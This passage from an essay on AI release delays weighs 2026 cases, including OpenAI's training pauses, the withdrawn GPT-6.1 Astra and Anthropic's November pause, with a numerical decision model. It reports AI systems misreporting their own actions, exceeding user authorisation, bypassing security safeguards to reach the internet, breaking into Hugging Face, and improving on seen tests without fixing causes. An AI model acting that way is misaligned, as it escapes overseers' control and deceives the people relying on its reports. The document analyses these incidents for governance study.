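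Quartz remarked that the warning came "from a podium built out of venture capital". Mowshowitz shares Amodei's support for chip export controls, but complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei's essay in effect affirms a commitment to racing and rules out doing very much about it. Tax Research UK, a blog on economic policy, objected that the outcome is "politically chosen" rather than determined in advance by the technology.

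Amodei's essay partly supports that last objection. He proposes denying authoritarian countries the chips they need, which he thinks would slow them by a few years and give democracies time to develop AI more carefully. If export controls can do that, policy affects how fast AI develops, even if AI will eventually arrive regardless.

The claim is also about building AI, while a company choosing a release date has a narrower decision to make. Even if a rival is certain to release a model with the same flaw, the value of waiting depends heavily on how soon "nearly as fast" is. Suppose again that the flaw would do its harm evenly over a year and that a second flawed model would add no harm. In the numerical example, waiting is worth about −17 if the rival's model arrives after two months and 10 if it arrives after six. Waiting breaks even at four and a half months, well within the range of lags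 that researchers measured in 2026. Someone can therefore believe that powerful AI is inevitable and still think that a particular release should wait.

Amodei accepts inevitability but still wants AI companies regulated. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he compares AI models to aeroplanes and calls for compulsory testing by qualified third parties. Governments could block a release that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could accelerate those dangers. Such a law would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, which is some evidence that he is not arguing only for his company's convenience. But it could also suit Anthropic, since a large company can afford the tests more easily than a small one.

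## What happened when companies held models back

Two numbers in the calculation are especially hard to estimate in advance: d, the chance that a delay finds and fixes the flaw, and q-wait, the chance that a rival releases an unfixed model even if the company waits. Past delays offer some evidence about both, but there have been few, and most took place within an eight-month period in 2026.

### GPT-2

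OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019 but published only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, spam and abuse in bulk. It published larger versions in May and August, and the largest on November 5, 264 days after the announcement. In the meantime, OpenAI worked on ways to detect the model's output, and outside researchers studied how people might misuse the model.

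Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said in June that he had built a model the same size as OpenAI's and would publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to the company. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published theirs. Anyone able to run it then had a substitute, so OpenAI's delay held back few skilled users during roughly its last eleven weeks.

Leahy's decision suggests that a delay can make a particular rival less likely to release. His decision hardly affected the outcome, because one other release was enough to make a comparable model available.

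When OpenAI published the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A substitute had been public for more than two months by then, so the expected harm was probably smaller than OpenAI had feared. The delay may still have been reasonable given what the company knew in February.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that the defenders in Project Glasswing could use it first. Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 within five months and also limited access at first to selected security partners. It may have been following Anthropic's example, or it may have wanted experts to try the model before the launch. Either way, a company that waits benefits when its rival postpones an open release. In the earlier example of a flaw that causes harm evenly over a year, each month the rival delays its release adds almost 7 units to the value of waiting.

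### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 because its agents had broken into Hugging Face and early signs suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The company gave these reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated August 18.

OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources into safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). It planned to make its research environments more secure, monitor more of its models' written reasoning, and do more alignment research.

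None of this kept GPT-6 Astra off the market for long. OpenAI had launched it by September 11, when Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the model was straining the company's computing capacity. OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

Later in September, OpenAI again delayed the training of its most powerful models. According to Lotz, it did so because an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. In October, the company stopped letting frontier models use the internet during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

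Of the 2026 cases, this one comes closest to testing d, and the result is not encouraging. OpenAI set out in August to secure its research environments, and within weeks it was dealing with another model that had got past its controls. The model may have done so before the August work was finished, or by a route nobody had thought to close, but a few weeks of effort evidently did not solve the general problem. Cutting off internet access is cruder and probably easier to check.

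### The call to pace the frontier

Between OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which alarmed him because he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of AI agents could hijack computers across the entire internet.

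By "pacing", Amodei did not mean that companies should stop training models. They should take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and let outside evaluators confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

- AI companies give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
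- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei said the second step would need government support because some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult.

Amodei also argued that extra time had become more useful. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers have something to study. In effect, he was claiming that d had risen. But the benefit he described would come from an extra year or two, far longer than any delay companies announced in 2026.

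### Who joined, and in what order

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed almost at once. In his reply, which Reece (2026) reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* on September 12, he promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators on the same terms. Altman expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Fudenberg and Koh add that Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back international work on the necessary tools.

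OpenAI's position had changed considerably since June. That month, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. The same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules (The Inquirer, 2026).

The dates give only weak support to the idea that Anthropic's example changed OpenAI's mind. OpenAI had already paused training in August. By September 11, Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to Siddiqui. On the same day, *'No one is prepared for the consequences'* (Cawley, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist wanted AI development to slow down. OpenAI's own security incidents explain the change better than an essay that appeared at about the same time.

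The promise about evaluators is the clearest case of one company copying another. It burdens a company much less than a delay does, though it could make later delays easier to verify.

Critics doubted that the companies would give up much. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but remarked that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. He also rejected Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and banking supervisors, because banking supervisors can rely on serious government penalties. Fudenberg and Koh mention others who warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading firms from competition.

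Anthropic had been sceptical about acting alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company's comment that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. This amounts to a forecast that q-wait would be high.

A rival's public support for a slowdown is only weak evidence against this forecast. If a company thinks its rival is equally likely to hold back during a delay (q-wait = 0.5) or to take advantage of it (q-wait = 0.95), and a rival willing to hold back would endorse a slowdown 90% of the time and an unwilling one 60%, an endorsement raises the chance that the rival is willing from 50% to 60%. In the numerical example, with s and q-release at 0.9, this raises the value of waiting from about −0.5 to 3. If unwilling rivals were as likely as willing ones to endorse a slowdown, an endorsement would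 leave the chance at 50%.

### The model that failed its tests

On September 28, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October, according to *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The model had got worse on two safety tests. It did not always describe its own actions accurately, and it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised, trying to use outside tools or services even where this might be unsafe.

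Beaumont reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The flaw may therefore have been a side effect of the persistence that made the model attractive. If so, fixing it could make the model less useful, which would be a drawback of delaying the release.

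OpenAI's position differed from the one in the numerical example, where the company only suspects a flaw and p is 0.1. Here the tests had already found the problem, so p was close to 1. With the other numbers unchanged, and s and q both at 0.9, waiting is worth

1 × 0.8 × 1000 × 0.19 − 30 = 122

instead of −15. It remains worthwhile as long as the chance of a fix is above about 16%. A rival matters much less once a model has failed a test than when the company merely wants to keep testing.

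This depends on how much harm the failure would have caused. If L were 100 instead of 1000, waiting would again be worth −15. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a complex systems researcher at City St George's, University of London, noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. He still thought OpenAI was right to withhold it, and found it peculiar that anyone debated the matter. He said nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a vehicle whose brakes sometimes fail.

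The type of flaw also favoured waiting, because a model that goes beyond its instructions mostly endangers the people and organisations that use it, and a rival's model would endanger others. If L is 100 but s is 0.5, waiting is worth 14.

### A rival's launch on the same day

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra. According to 吕, Sonnet 5.5 had the same price as its predecessor, generated text over 30% faster, and could cut the cost of a task by up to 30%.

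A company cannot prepare a model launch in a day, so Anthropic would almost certainly have released Sonnet 5.5 whatever OpenAI decided. The launch is therefore not evidence of how Anthropic reacts to a competitor's delay. Sonnet 5.5 was also a mid-range product rather than a direct replacement for Astra. Anthropic gave it protections against hacking that it had previously reserved for stronger models, and added filters meant to stop rivals from copying the model's abilities through large numbers of queries. Anthropic acknowledged that no set of tests could reliably catch every way the model might fail.

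OpenAI and Anthropic were both enthusiastic about slowing down, but they still launched products. Yicai, which also published 吕's report, wrote on September 23 that the two companies had released cheaper new models on the same day.

### Replacing a flawed model

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, that autumn, so users waited at most a little over two months from the start of October, when GPT-6.1 might have appeared. Replacing a flawed model with one that lacks the flaw achieves the purpose of a delay as well as repairing it would, but the release of a new version does not by itself show that the flaw is gone.

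Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said in his response for the Science Media Centre that a developer can train a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem without removing its cause, so the improvement also has to appear on other tests. He welcomed OpenAI's decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices.

Suppose a model misreports its actions in 10% of runs, both on the original test and on a new one its developers have never seen. After the repair, the rate falls to 2% on the original test and 6% on the new one, which is an 80% reduction on the original but only 40% on the new one. If harm falls in proportion to the rate on the new test, d is effectively 0.4 instead of 0.8, and the value of waiting without a rival drops from 50 to 10.

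Denis Newman-Griffis, of the University of Sheffield, called the decision a small step and said that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". He wanted governments to set enforceable limits rather than rely on voluntary restraint.

### Anthropic's November delays

Anthropic disclosed several delays on November 30, and some reports ran them together. CyberScoop described six weeks as the time by which the company had put off a release. But the passage from Amodei's essay that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* applies the six weeks to pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. The company had separately held back releases and limited its own staff's use of a model:

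| What Anthropic delayed | Reason | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining of its next model | To protect the weights better and improve alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| General release of new frontier models | The filters that detect misuse were not good enough | Until the filters improve |
| Full use of a frontier model inside the company | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | Not specified |

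Only the pause in general releases kept finished models from the public. Amodei wrote that it had pushed back some launches.

Anthropic delayed pretraining because it wanted the next generation of models to meet a higher standard than it could offer at the time. According to Amodei, no security incident prompted the delay. In the preceding months, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models' capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were now following, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

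Moving these people makes the commitment more credible, since a company that only wanted good publicity could have postponed the start date and left everyone in their usual jobs. It also makes the delay more likely to achieve something. Whether it did will not be clear before January, so the case cannot yet be used to estimate d.

Amodei considered six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. But Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, eleven days after an IPO that had raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay. One day's share price is a poor measure of how much a delay hurts a company, because the announcement also contained much other news. Still, a reputation for care may make up for some of what a company loses by waiting.

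### How rivals responded

On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz's account of the essay also mentions shared safety standards, but no matching delay by OpenAI. By contrast, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement the day before for a leap in its Gemini models' abilities, according to Constantin.

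Neither reaction reveals much about q-wait. OpenAI had evidently been working on its essay already, and Google DeepMind spoke before Anthropic's announcement.

A company also learns little from a few days in which a rival neither matches nor counters its delay. Suppose a rival that ignores the delay releases a comparable model after five months on average, and one that holds back does so after ten. After five days without a release, a company that initially thought both equally likely should be only 50.4% sure that the rival is holding back. It should be 53% sure after six weeks and 80% sure after about 14 months. A rival's reaction to a postponed training run is even harder to observe than its reaction to a delayed release, because companies seldom announce when they plan to start training.

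Amodei believes Anthropic's example influences its competitors. In his November essay, he acknowledged that a company has more influence when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic therefore pushes other companies both to adopt better practices and to race towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate, so he thinks the better practices don't make up for the racing. If he is right, a careful company could reduce q-wait by delaying one model and raise it again by launching the next.

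### Restraint in company

The order of events in 2026 is consistent with OpenAI and Anthropic responding to each other's restraint. OpenAI's August pause came before Amodei's call, and its second pause came before Anthropic's. But both companies also faced political pressure. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after OpenAI withdrew its model. By the time Anthropic announced its delays, midterm voters had shown hostility to AI and the leader of the House Democrats had promised to make regulation a priority, according to CyberScoop. Companies that expect new laws have reason to appear careful regardless of what their rivals do.

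Companies also choose when to delay, and they are likely to do so when they have little to lose or when the flaw is obvious. OpenAI was short of computing capacity in September, so it may have had less to lose by postponing another demanding model. The record doesn't include delays that companies never attempted because they would have lost too much. An average of the known cases would therefore probably understate how much companies usually lose by waiting.

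The common call to slow down creates a further problem. Suppose that it lowers a rival's chance of releasing an unfixed model from 0.9 to 0.6, whether or not the company delays. A company that delays at the same time may take credit for the whole reduction and expect the same reaction next time. With s at 0.9, the consequences are:

| Situation | q-release | q-wait | Value of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
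| What the company believes its delay achieves | 0.9 | 0.6 | 10 |
| What happens during the common call | 0.6 | 0.6 | 7 |
| What happens if the company later delays alone | 0.9 | 0.9 | −15 |

The mistake does little harm at first, because the company is right to wait during the common call for a slowdown, even if it misunderstands why. It does more harm later, when the company delays alone and its rival ignores the delay. Most of the 2026 delays happened while industry leaders were publicly discussing a slowdown, so they provide little evidence about what happens when one company delays alone.

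Some rivals did not take part in the discussion. Moonshot AI, for example, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, while leading American companies were holding models back. As a result, q-wait for misuse may have stayed high even if every company that endorsed the call kept its word.

### Records that would help

The most useful record for estimating q-wait would be a rival's release plan, dated before it learned of the delay, along with its actual release date. If a company planned to launch on October 20, learned of a competitor's delay on September 28 and launched on December 1, its internal documents might show whether the competitor's decision influenced the change, which can't be determined from a public release date alone.

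Companies would not want to show each other their plans, and competition law might forbid it. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic, who include METR staff, could keep confidential records of these plans and publish only how far each release date moved and why. They could also record a company's reasons for a delay before the company announces it, when it is less able to adjust them to suit the reaction.

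For d, evaluators would need results from before and after the delay, obtained under the same conditions and including some from tests the developers had not seen. For GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the relevant figures are how often each model misreports its actions and exceeds its authorisation. The company should also say at the start what result would let it end the delay. Outsiders can judge whether Anthropic is right to end or extend its pause in January only if they know what result it requires.

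A handful of well-documented cases could be informative. Suppose a rival releases an unfixed model on time in 90% of cases if it ignores a competitor's delay, and in 50% if it tends to hold back too. Across five independent delays, the chance of three or fewer on-time releases would be 8% if the rival ignored them and 81% if it tended to hold back. But the 2026 cases are far from independent, since the same few companies made the decisions under the same pressures, so five delays in one autumn may provide little more evidence than one.

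A company with several minor releases, and little preference between releasing each one now or in a month, could choose at random which to postpone. The others would serve as a small control group, letting evaluators compare how rivals' plans change. Rivals might ignore a minor delay but react strongly to a major one, so the results would not apply directly to a model like Astra. But they would help separate the effect of the company's own delay from the effects of other events in the industry that month.
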